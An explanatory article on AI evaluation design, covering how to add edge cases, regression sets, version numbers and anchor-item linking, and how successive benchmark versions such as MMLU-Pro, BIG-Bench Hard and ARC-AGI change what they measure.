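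Readers can check such a result against scores on an unfiltered companion set. In the school-notice example, the team would keep all sixty notices and publish each model's score on them beside its score on the forty. The checking models have already answered the twenty discarded notices, so only new models need extra runs. The strongest checking model and the new model both score 50% on the full sixty, which shows that the filter caused the 20-point gap on the forty.

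Sixty questions would be too few for a close comparison, because each score has a standard error of about 6.5 points. A larger, unfiltered companion set may be saturated, which is often why a team filters. The companion set is then most useful for checking large gaps on the filtered test. If a panel member trails an outsider by 20 points on the filtered questions but ties with it on a large companion set, the team should not rank the outsider higher because of the filtered score.

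## Adding edge cases to an evaluation suite

After a new question passes its checks, maintainers must decide where to put it, and their choice can change which model ranks higher. Many new questions are edge cases, items at the margin of what a task covers, where a system that handles ordinary items may fail. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers who build products on its models, gives the examples of a customer who writes in another language, asks two things at once or types only "returns". Users also ask for special formats or try to override the system's instructions.

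### Where a new item can go

Suppose a team has a test of 1,000 items, on which model A scores 95% and model B scores 93%. The team adds 250 edge cases, and A gets 40% of them right while B gets 60%. The table shows how the same answers produce different scores.

| Where the 250 edge cases go | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (old test only) | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Added to the old test | 84.0% | 86.4% |
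| Swapped for 250 old items that both models solve | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Separate subset with its own score | 95.0% and 40.0% | 93.0% and 60.0% |
| Separate subset, averaged equally with the old test | 67.5% | 76.5% |

Replacing existing items with edge cases keeps the test the same size, so it costs no more to run. It lowers scores more than adding edge cases does, because the team also removes 250 correctly answered items. But nobody will notice if a later model fails the removed items.

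A team can report newly written edge cases as a separate subset, so that readers can see the results on both the edge cases and the original suite. Two benchmarks have subsets like this made from existing items. BigCodeBench-Hard contains 148 of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, and HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 of the 5,000 medical conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench. These items were chosen partly because models did badly on them, so a low score on either subset partly reflects the selection.

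The drawback is that people want one number. In a blog post on what makes an evaluation succeed, Wei argues for a single headline metric. But somebody has to choose how to combine the subsets, even if they choose a plain average. In the last row of the table, 250 edge cases count as much as 1,000 ordinary items.

Maintainers can also keep new items hidden or replace them regularly. LiveBench does both, replacing some of its questions and holding back the newest ones for a while. Akhtar and colleagues recommend rotating hidden subsets, although they found no detectable benefit from keeping a test private in their own data. A hidden set is still useful for checking a public one. If a later model gets 90% of the public edge cases right but only 60% of hidden ones of the same kind and difficulty, it has probably learned the public items rather than the skill. However, outsiders can't look for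 wrong answer keys in a hidden set, and scores from different editions of a rotating set are not directly comparable.

### How many edge cases it takes to change the ranking

If model A scores 95% on the old items and 40% on the edge cases, and model B scores 93% and 60%, A's overall lead shrinks as edge cases are added. The lead is 2 − 22w points, where w is the share of the test made up of edge cases, so it reaches zero when w is 1/11, or about 9%. With 1,000 old items, the models tie at 100 edge cases, each with 990 right answers out of 1,100, and B leads if the team adds more.

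The 9% is a rough figure. If we treat the scores as independent, the 95% interval for A's lead on the old items is about zero to four points. With a four-point lead, A would stay ahead until edge cases made up 17% of the test. It is much clearer that B leads on the edge cases, by somewhere between 11 and 29 points.

More data would make the tipping point more precise, but the team would still have to choose what share of edge cases to use. One option is to match how often they occur in real requests. If that is 1% of the time, A is more accurate overall, at 94.5% to B's 92.7%. The better choice also depends on how much harm each mistake does. In 10,000 requests, A makes 198 fewer mistakes than B on ordinary requests and 20 more on edge cases, so B is better if a mistake on an edge case does more than about ten times as much harm as an ordinary one. A missed coach might well do that much harm,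 unlike a badly formatted reply.

OpenAI warns against test sets that don't reflect the requests a product receives. Anthropic similarly advises developers to mirror the real distribution of tasks, but also to account for edge cases. If edge cases make up 1% of requests, a simple random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten, too few for a useful score. A team can instead write 250 edge cases, enough to measure performance on them, and give them a combined weight of 1% in the overall score. It should publish the weight and the separate scores so that readers who care more about edge cases can recalculate the overall score.

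### What developers require of a new item

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) recommends that tests of agents, which are systems that use tools over many steps, start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It suggests that developers look for these failures in their list of known bugs and in customers' support requests, and begin with those that affect users most. It argues that a small number of tasks is enough at first because early changes to a product tend to have large effects.

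A suite of 50 tasks can reliably detect only large differences. If two versions of an agent each solve about half the tasks, their scores must differ by around 20 points to fall outside the usual margin of error, unless the developer compares them task by task. Wei recommends at least 1,000 examples. That seems more suitable for researchers comparing finished models, while 50 tasks may be plenty for a team whose product still breaks often.

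Anthropic also says that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes a task, and that the instructions should mention everything the grader checks. Each task should have a reference solution that is confirmed to pass. If a leading model fails a task on all of 100 attempts, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the team fixed the faults and gave the model less restrictive software to work with, the score rose to 95%.

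OpenAI used a different rule for its Evals repository, a public collection to which anyone could submit a test. The submission form that JunShern filled in, which dates from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's main model, asked for at least 15 good examples of one kind of failure. The examples had to be tasks that a person could do but either GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo could not. Each test also needed correct answers or a thorough marking guide. OpenAI would probably reject a test if GPT-4 scored above 90%.

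With only 15 examples, a single answer can decide whether a test is accepted, since 14 right answers is 93% and 13 is 87%. A test on which GPT-4 is right 95% of the time would have a 17% chance of being accepted. The project also had trouble keeping up with submissions. In *Prompt to review acceptance criteria for openai/evals PRs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user counted 462 open submissions and wrote that only a handful were getting any real feedback.

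A set of items can also be unbalanced even if each item is sound. JunShern's submission included samples from other tests in the repository, one of which has questions about whether the Belarusian translations of two English words rhyme. The correct answer to all 50 sampled items is "NONE", so a model that always gave that answer would get full marks on them. Anthropic ran into a related problem when testing whether Claude searches the web at the right times. A test with only questions that need a search would reward a model for searching every time, so the team added questions that Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

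The invented school notices also need edge cases. If the final time in every new notice is the correct answer, a model can pass by always giving the last time listed. The team should add notices such as "The coach leaves at 8:15 and returns at 15:40", where the second time doesn't replace the first.

Contributors to Inspect Evals, a shared collection of more than 200 tests that began at the UK's AI Security Institute, must provide more paperwork because they submit whole benchmarks. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* requires a quality review and a report on whether the test's name, data and scoring fit what it is meant to measure. Contributors must also analyse each model's attempts, or a random 100 if there are more. They may use AI agents for much of this, but a human maintainer reviews the code before accepting it.

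### Moving solved items to a regression set

A regression set contains items that models once failed and now pass. According to Anthropic, a test of a new ability should start with a low pass rate. Once the agent passes nearly all the tasks, the team can move them to a regression set and run them continuously. The pass rate there should stay close to 100%, and a drop suggests a recent change broke something. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs one suite to measure quality and another to catch regressions.

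The team has to be careful about when it moves a task to the regression set, because an agent can pass a task by luck. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks. It will solve about 20 in one run. If the team moves those 20 to the regression set, the agent will fail about ten of them in the next run and will seem to have gotten worse, even though it hasn't changed. Requiring four passes in a row would reduce the chance of moving such a task to about 6%.

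Even reliable items can produce false alarms. An agent that solves each of 200 tasks 99% of the time will fail two per run on average, and only 13% of its runs will be perfect. The team should repeat a failed task several times before blaming the latest change.

Moving solved items to another set also lowers the score on the remaining items. If an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks and the team moves 60 of the solved ones, the agent's score on the remaining 40 is 25%, although its ability hasn't changed. Neither set can show progress over time by itself, so the team needs a fixed set of items or a way to connect scores from different versions.

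### Version numbers and re-running old models

Shared testing tools use version numbers to show that a test has changed. In the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks, each task has a version number. The harness's *Your First Task* requires contributors to raise this number after any breaking change and describe the change in the task's documentation. The OpenAI Evals repository put the version in the test's name. OpenAI explained that a changed test needs a new version because the same test should give similar results whenever someone runs it on the same model.

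Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* uses versions such as 3-A, where the number changes with anything that could affect scores and the letter changes with how people run the test. New items, corrected answer keys, different prompts and different scoring rules all raise the number. If a contributor only renames a setting, the letter changes and old scores remain comparable. Adding a single edge case would therefore turn 3-A into 4-A. Separating the two seems useful because readers couldn't tell from a single version number whether an old score is still comparable.

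A change to an evaluation can affect scores even if the questions stay the same. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Its move from version 3-A to 4-B in February 2026 raised the time limit to six minutes per item. If GPT-4o was tested on the old version and GPT-5 on the new one, some of GPT-5's lead could come from the longer time limit.

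Running GPT-4o on the new version or GPT-5 on the old one would make the comparison fair. In the guide's illustrative figures, the original gap of 4.6 points falls to 3.5 when both models are run on the new version and to 3.1 when both are run on the old one. The standard errors are between four and seven points, so none of these gaps would show that GPT-5 is better.

For new edge cases, only the first approach helps, since the old version doesn't contain them, and it requires access to the old model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and o3 for removal on 11 December 2026, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for removal on 23 October. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models, so a team has time to run an outgoing model on any new items it has drafted. The team should also save the full answers so that it can regrade them without the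 model if it later corrects an answer key.

OpenAI scheduled its hosted Evals platform, which is separate from the public Evals repository, to shut down on 30 November 2026. OpenAI (2026) recommends that customers move to Promptfoo, an open-source program. A team that keeps its test items, grading rules and results in ordinary files will find such a move easier.

### Linking scores with anchor items

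When nobody can run an old model any more, a team can estimate its score on new items using anchor items, which stay the same from one version of the suite to the next. Suppose model C answered 80% of 200 anchor items correctly before its developer withdrew it, and model D answers 90% of the same anchors and 70% of 250 new items correctly. The team can use these three scores to estimate how C would have done on the new items.

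Subtracting D's ten-point lead gives 60%, but this is too simple. Ten points near the top of the scale usually reflect a bigger difference in skill than ten points in the middle. In the simplest version of item response theory, the ratio between two models' odds of success is the same on every item. C got 80 anchors right for every 20 wrong, which gives odds of 4, and D's odds are 90/10, or 9. On the new items, D's odds are 70/30, or 2.33. C's odds should therefore be

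2.33 × 4/9 = 1.04,

which corresponds to a score of 1.04/2.04, or 51%.

This calculation, known as linking, treats the items within each set as equally difficult. It is also imprecise; if the three scores have independent errors, the 95% interval for C's score on the new items runs from about 35% to 66%. More anchors would help, but only if models still fail some of them. If C got 198 of 200 anchors right and D got 199, that one-item difference would make D's odds of a correct answer about twice C's.

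Leaked anchors cause a different error. If D had memorised the answers to some of them during training and scored 95% instead of 90%, its odds would rise from 9 to 19, and the estimate for C would drop from 51% to 33%.

The most serious problem with linking is that it assumes the old and new items test the same skill. Suppose A's developer had withdrawn it before the team wrote the 250 edge cases. On the old test, A's odds are 95/5, or 19, and B's are 93/7, or 13.3. B got 60% of the edge cases right, so its odds there are 1.5, and linking predicts a score of 68% for A. A actually scored 40%. The old items contain no information about the weakness that the edge cases exposed, so adding more old items would not have fixed the estimate.

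Anchors should therefore include edge cases of each kind, and the team should keep them in later revisions even after newer models answer them easily. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a larger version of this idea, a reusable bank of items of known difficulty, like the one in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. Like the anchors, the bank works only if its items cover what the team wants to compare.

### Whether a suite becomes a list of past incidents

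If a team adds an item for every failure it hears about, the suite may become a list of past incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that users' reports are sparse, come from people who choose to complain, and lean towards severe problems. Parents won't report a wrong answer they never notice. The number of complaints also depends on how many people saw a message, so a badly worded one sent to a large school could produce dozens.

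Suppose the school-notice team receives 60 complaints: 48 about revised times, nine about misread timetables and three about notices in two languages. If each complaint becomes an item, 80% of the new items will be about revised times. A developer could raise a model's score from 0% to 80% by fixing that one problem, while families who read bilingual notices would see no improvement.

The team can answer this objection by using complaints to add types of failure to the suite, then deciding how many items each type needs. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends a red-teaming plan that lists the categories to test, a minimum number of items for each, the range of difficulty and the marking rules. The school team might write 20 items for each of its three types. The items on revised times would include notices that move a time later, cancel a trip or change the meeting place, even if every complaint was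 about an earlier departure. The team can then weight the three types by how common or harmful they are.

This works well for types of failure that the team knows about, but it can't supply a type that nobody has reported. OpenAI advises developers to log everything and search the logs for test cases, which can help find unreported types if part of the search is random. A random sample of 300 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects 1% of all conversations. The chance is only 26% for a problem that affects 0.1%, and the reviewer still has to recognise the mistake.

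Old question types also need review. Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark, and a team could do this for each type separately. Wei stopped using Natural Questions, a test based on people's search queries, once the answer key was more likely than GPT-4 to be wrong when the two disagreed.

The objection matters much less for a regression set, which is meant to catch known faults when they return. A list of past incidents is a reasonable way to do that. The team could keep all 48 complaints about revised times in that set, as long as it leaves them out of the score it uses to compare models.

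## What successive versions of a benchmark measure

Maintainers who add edge cases to a suite keep most of the old items, but when a benchmark is badly saturated, researchers often replace most of it and keep part of the name, as with MMLU-Pro or BIG-Bench Hard. The shared name suggests the new version measures the same ability with harder questions, which is only sometimes true.

### Harder questions and different questions

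A new version of a benchmark is more difficult if it requires more of the same ability. It measures a different construct if it requires another ability, or another mix of abilities, so that a model can improve on one version without improving on the other. In the invented school-notice test, the team could make the notices harder by revising each stated time twice instead of once. If the team gave the model a parent's whole inbox and asked whether the trip was still on, the model would also have to search for messages and decide when it had read enough. A model that reads single notices perfectly might fail at that.

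*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes MMLU-Robust, a test that adds plausible wrong options to questions from MMLU-Pro. This comes close to changing only the difficulty. Extra options lower scores even if nothing else changes. If a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest, it scores 70% with four options and 64% with ten.

Item response theory offers a rough check on whether two versions of a benchmark measure the same ability. In its simplest version, a harder test multiplies every model's odds of success by the same fraction. If that fraction is a quarter, a model that scored 90% on the old version (odds of 9) should score 69% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% should score 50%. If the second model scores 10% instead, a single scale of ability doesn't fit both versions. The new version may require another ability, though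 leaked items or different testing software could produce the same pattern.

### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

By early 2024, most leading models scored 86% or 87% on MMLU, about what GPT-4 had scored in March 2023. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to three features of the test. Each question had only three wrong options, so a model could use shortcuts to find the right one. Most questions needed knowledge but little reasoning. Some had a wrong answer marked as correct or no right answer at all, which lowered the highest score a model could be expected to reach.

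MMLU-Pro used eight models to filter out 5,886 of MMLU's 13,937 questions as too easy. It then added science and engineering problems from a website and two existing datasets, and used GPT-4-Turbo to write more wrong answers, for up to ten options per question. This introduced new errors in the MMLU questions, where reviewers found 1,953 cases of an option marked wrong that was actually right, compared with 350 wrong answer keys. After the review, MMLU-Pro had 12,032 questions with an average of 9.47 options.

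MMLU-Pro separated GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo better than MMLU did. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, while GPT-4-Turbo scored 86.5% and 63.7%, so the gap between them grew from 2.2 points to 8.9. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so even a 2.2-point gap is well outside the sampling error. But rewording the instructions typically moved MMLU scores by four or five points, which could hide a gap of that size. Rewording moved MMLU-Pro scores by only about two points.

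It also changed what the score means. Wang and colleagues compared models that wrote out their reasoning with the same models answering directly.

| Model | Gain from written reasoning on MMLU (points) | Gain on MMLU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | −0.2 | 15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-7B | −3.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | −3.9 | 3.9 |

GPT-4o gained less from reasoning in writing on MMLU than on MMLU-Pro, partly because it already scored 87.2% on MMLU without written reasoning and had less room to improve. But its errors also fell by a smaller proportion, 12% on MMLU compared with 41% on MMLU-Pro.

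Some of this shift comes from a change in the mix of subjects. The filter removed 60% of the business questions, 57% of history and 55% of psychology, but only 16% of mathematics. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the first three subjects are relatively simple. The differences may be due as much to the eight filter models, which were small and probably bad at mathematics. Mathematics rose from 7.6% of the questions in MMLU to 11.2% in MMLU-Pro, and 93% of the engineering questions in MMLU-Pro came from the website.

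MMLU-Pro still tests a lot of knowledge. In a sample of 120 wrong answers from GPT-4o, experts attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. The new version seems to partly change what the benchmark measures, covering the same broad subject matter but giving more weight to reasoning.

The new version gave models more room to improve, but leading models had reached about 90% by the end of 2025, so little of that room is left. The new version also has the filter problem Li found, which may have disadvantaged small models built on Llama 2.

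### BIG-Bench, BIG-Bench Hard and BIG-Bench Extra Hard

By 2022, models had overtaken the average human rater on some of BIG-Bench's 204 tasks, so a score on the whole suite mixed solved tasks with unsolved ones. BIG-Bench Hard kept 23 tasks, and *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the selection rules. BIG-Bench Hard's makers excluded tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human scores for comparison, and tasks that did not use multiple choice or an exact match with the answer key. They also excluded every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater.

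Only the last rule selects tasks because models failed them. The others make the suite easier to run and compare, but they also narrow it to short answers that a program can mark. A model's score on BIG-Bench Hard therefore does not measure how well it handles the open-ended tasks in the original BIG-Bench. Most of this change in what the benchmark measures is unrelated to difficulty.

The makers selected whole tasks, while the MMLU-Pro filter selected single questions. A task about working out dates therefore keeps its easy questions as well as its hard ones, so a later model that gets the easy ones wrong will still lose marks.

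The 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard were hard at first partly because of how researchers asked the questions. GPT-3, PaLM and other models of the time scored below the average human rater when asked to answer directly. Later models reached near-perfect scores on many of the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues cited the benchmark as an example of a test that had lasted, but the best models now have little room to improve on it.

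BIG-Bench Extra Hard followed in 2025. It replaced each of the 23 tasks with a new one meant to require similar reasoning but be much harder. At release, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best model specialised in reasoning scored 44.8%. The gap may mean that the new tasks depend more on long written reasoning than the old ones did, or the specialised model may simply have been better. Comparing both models' scores on both versions would help to distinguish these explanations.

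Those two figures are harmonic averages, which give extra weight to a model's worst tasks. For n tasks with accuracies a₁ to aₙ, the harmonic average is

n / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ).

A model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic average of 18%. A model that scores 50% on both tasks averages 50% by either method. Switching from the ordinary to the harmonic average therefore changes the headline score from a measure of total correct answers to one that favors models with no weak task, even if every question stays the same.

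Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small Google model, now leads LLM Stats' leaderboard for *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* with 74.4%. If that score is an ordinary average, it can't be compared directly with the 44.8%. The leaderboard has only nine models, and the top three are all Gemma 4 models, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

### ARC-AGI 1, 2 and 3

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 as a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

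Programs could solve many of these puzzles by trying huge numbers of possible rules, which takes computing power but little insight. The second version, released in 2025, kept the grids but left out puzzles that could be solved this way. The third, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no stated rules or goal.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the tests, explains that a player of the games has to explore to get information, build a model of how the game works, decide what the goal is, and plan a route to it while correcting mistakes. The grid puzzles need no exploring, because the examples are all on the page, and the solver already knows the goal. In principle, then, the second version changes the difficulty of the test, while the third changes what it measures.

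ARC Prize's published scores fit this fairly well. The last two columns of the table show the odds check. If only the difficulty changed, the numbers within each of these columns should be roughly equal.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Odds on 2 ÷ odds on 1 | Odds on 3 ÷ odds on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 0.35 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0.25 | 6.7 |
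| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 0.23 | 2.8 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% | 0.21 | 0.017 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.2% | 0.21 | 0.001 |

From the first version to the second, most models' odds of success fell to between a sixth and a quarter of their earlier value. The odds fell further for two weaker models outside the table, but a single scale of skill describes most of the leaderboard reasonably well. From the second version to the third, each model's odds changed by a factor of between 0.001 and 6.7. The version 3 games were easier than the version 2 puzzles for the leading models and nearly impossible for the others.

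This is strong evidence that the third version can't go on the same scale as the first two, but weaker evidence that it requires a different ability. Because a game takes many moves, a modest difference in one skill could produce a very large difference in scores. A player who makes the right decision 99% of the time gets through 40 decisions without an error 67% of the time. At 90%, the chance is only 1.5%.

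Scores also depend heavily on the harness, the program that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second harness, adapted to the provider, preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the first, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the second, at $19,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar result for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

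With the standard harness, the score also depends on how well a model takes notes for itself. That seems out of place in a test of reasoning, since human players don't have to forget their thinking after each move. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that the games isolate abstract reasoning, and the score with preserved reasoning is probably closer to that aim. That score is less suitable for comparing companies, unless every model gets a harness that suits it equally well.

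In the same analysis, ARC Prize staff wrote down a winning strategy for each public game, then had AI coding agents compare it with the model's recorded reasoning to find where the model went wrong. This comparison could help separate a failure to explore from a failure to plan, which a total score can't do.

R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the third version came out, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest at 0.50%. People could solve every game. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a general pattern, in which tests meant to stay hard for years saturate within months.

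The strongest models are now close to saturating all three versions. Five models tie at 98.5% on the first. On the second, their scores range from 91.3% to 95.8%, a gap that could be noise if the test has about 120 puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the third version with a provider adapter.

Smaller systems are catching up too. In this year's contest, the best entry on a private set of version 2 puzzles scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and the best entry on version 3 scored 72.56%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as purpose-built for the prize, so their scores are weaker evidence of general reasoning than the same scores from a general-purpose model.

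### What the theory says about further rounds

None of these benchmarks has gone beyond three versions. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, examines what would happen if the cycle continued for many rounds. In its theoretical setup, the collected cases are used for training as well as testing, and the aim is to produce better models.

Suppose developers can always train a model that is wrong on at most a small share, ε, of whatever data they receive. They train a first model on ordinary cases. Annotators find the cases it gets wrong, and the organisers mix these with the ordinary data in equal parts. The developers train a second model on this mixture, and annotators find its errors. The organisers then mix ordinary cases, the first model's errors and the second model's errors in equal parts. The developers train a third model on this new mixture and decide each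 case by a vote of the three models.

The vote is wrong only when at least two of the models are wrong. The second model is wrong on at most a fraction ε of its data, and half of that data consists of the first model's errors, so it repeats at most a fraction 2ε of those errors. Since the first model is wrong on at most ε of all cases, both are wrong on at most 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. Adding these bounds, the vote is wrong on at most 11ε² of cases, if the ordinary data match the cases that matter.

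With ε at 1%, three rounds reduce the error from 1% to at most 0.11%. With ε at 10%, the limit is 11%, which is no improvement, so the method provides a useful guarantee only for models that are already good.

Adding more rounds can't guarantee an error below the order of ε². However many rounds there are, and however the organisers weight the data and the votes, an unlucky sequence of models can leave the error at ε²/8 or more. In that sequence, every model gets the same small set of cases wrong, along with some new ones. The shared cases make up so little of each batch of errors that the next model can miss them again and still stay within its allowance. With ε at 1%, ε²/8 is one case in 80,000, far below 11 in 10,000, so further rounds could still help.

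A more complicated design reduces the error further, to the order of ε³. It uses nine rounds of annotation, split into three cycles of three, and each cycle starts from the combined errors of the earlier cycles.

Wrong labels make this problem worse. Suppose 5% of cases have random yes-or-no labels. Any model will be marked wrong on about half of them, or 2.5% of all cases. If the model makes real mistakes on another 0.5%, five out of six of its apparent errors are noise. Mixing those errors half and half with the original data raises the share of randomly labelled cases from 5% to 44%. The paper proves that when the share of random labels is larger than ε, these cases come to make up a substantial part of the training data. Faults become concentrated in the same way when a filter keeps only questions models fail, but here the next model is trained on the faulty cases.

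Most of the assumptions favor the method. They are that annotators find every error, that data are unlimited and, except in the result on noise, that a perfect model exists. The limit on further rounds, however, describes the worst case, so the researchers ran simulations to see whether bad sequences also occur in practice.

The simulations used small neural networks on photographs from CIFAR-10 and sentence pairs from SNLI. They included only examples that a first network had answered correctly, so that a perfect solution existed. New networks were then trained round after round, with more weight on earlier mistakes, and this process was repeated 100 times on the photographs and 50 times on the sentence pairs. On average, the networks' combined vote never reached zero error. Runs that resembled the theoretical worst case early on tended to end with more errors. Nobody wrote new examples,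 so the simulations can't show what happens when people think of new ways to fool a model.

### Twenty rounds with real writers

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran the cycle for 20 rounds with crowd workers. To make this affordable, they used only ten paragraphs from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Workers wrote statements about a paragraph, and the model had to decide whether each followed from it.

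One group wrote without a model. A second tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round on everything collected so far. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in total. After other workers checked the labels, about 7,000 statements per group remained.

To compare the three sets, the team trained models on each and tested them on about 1,000 statements that researchers had written without a model. Ordinary data worked best for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's statements scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on statements from the fixed model's group scored between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant. People scored 93.2%.

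Updating the model seems to have made writers keep finding something new. Their statements were longer, had more complex grammar and resembled one another less. They also contained fewer accidental clues, since a classifier shown the statement without the paragraph guessed the label correctly 69.7% of the time, against 75.4% for ordinary data. The third group's data was also better for training a different model, ALBERT, which scored 85.8% with it and 83.1% with the ordinary data.

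The advantage of adversarial collection did not carry over to other texts. On HANS and part of MultiNLI, models trained on the three sets did about equally well, and no better than the model the team had started with. Each adversarial statement also cost about twice as much. Wallace and colleagues conclude that adversarial collection with a regularly updated model can be more useful than ordinary collection in the long run. Their evidence supports this conclusion for new statements about the same paragraphs, but not for reading in general.

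This doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out a guarantee in the worst case. Twenty successful rounds on ten paragraphs are not the worst case. The theory also compares many rounds with three, while the experiment compares kinds of data after the same number of rounds. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because their models' scores were beginning to level off, which fits the theory.

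Their models were also far from the theoretical limit, since ε²/8 is only about 0.3% if we take the final error of 15.6% as ε. The team trained on every valid statement, including those the model had classified correctly, whereas the theory adds only those it got wrong.

Both studies are about models that developers retrain on the collected cases, whereas the makers of an ordinary benchmark hope that nobody will train on its items. Neither the theorem nor the experiment shows how long an ordinary benchmark will distinguish between models, or whether a model that improves on it has improved at anything else.

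### Whether a new version has to keep the ordinary cases

Bowman and Dahl warn that a filter can remove from a test the skills that the checking model already has. This matters because, in their view, if one system clearly beats another on a benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. The test therefore has to cover the full range of language and behaviour that the task involves, including what current models already do well. They also point out that any imperfect model would fail completely on a test made up of its own errors, so a low score doesn't show that a test is good.

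They don't claim that the alternatives are easy. Questions from real users reflect what those users think a product can do, and experts tend to write about the phenomena they study.

Kiela and colleagues answered this kind of worry in their paper on Dynabench. They accept that adversarial collection can produce unnatural data, and they propose combining adversarial data with ordinary data, preferably from natural sources, so that a test covers both average and worst cases. They add that the worst case matters more than the average one for systems in critical uses. They also advise scoring models on every earlier round and on any good fixed test, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. They think throwing away old tests after writing new ones is as bad an idea for benchmarks as it is in software development.

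Keeping the earlier rounds solves only part of the problem. If the first adversary model could already handle negation, easy questions about negation never entered any round, so the ordinary test has to supply them. Anyone who adds that test to the reply largely accepts the objection, and the remaining dispute is over how much weight each part should get.

The three histories are good evidence for the premise that selecting for failure reduces coverage. MMLU-Pro kept every broad subject area, but its filter removed more than half of the questions in three of the named subjects. BIG-Bench Hard lost far more, though mostly through rules unrelated to failure. ARC-AGI-3 contains no grid puzzles because its makers wanted to test something else.

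Results on ARC-AGI-3 support the claim that model failures are not enough to make a test valid. Scores below 1% seemed to show that models failed to explore and plan, but OpenAI later tripled its models' scores by changing two settings.

Evidence is mixed on whether the items dropped from newer versions of a benchmark still matter. The four models that score above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 all score 98.5% on the original puzzles, so dropping the old items would not have hidden a weakness in any of them. We know this only because ARC Prize still publishes scores on the old versions.

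In tests of knowledge, the missing cases can clearly matter. In the 2024 results on MMLU-Pro, InternMath-20B-Plus, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 37.1% overall and Llama-2-70B scored 37.5%. InternMath scored 56.1% in mathematics and 20.5% in history, while Llama scored 26.8% and 45.9%. A filter that removes more than half of the history questions and a sixth of the mathematics questions raises InternMath's overall score relative to Llama's, even though neither model has changed.
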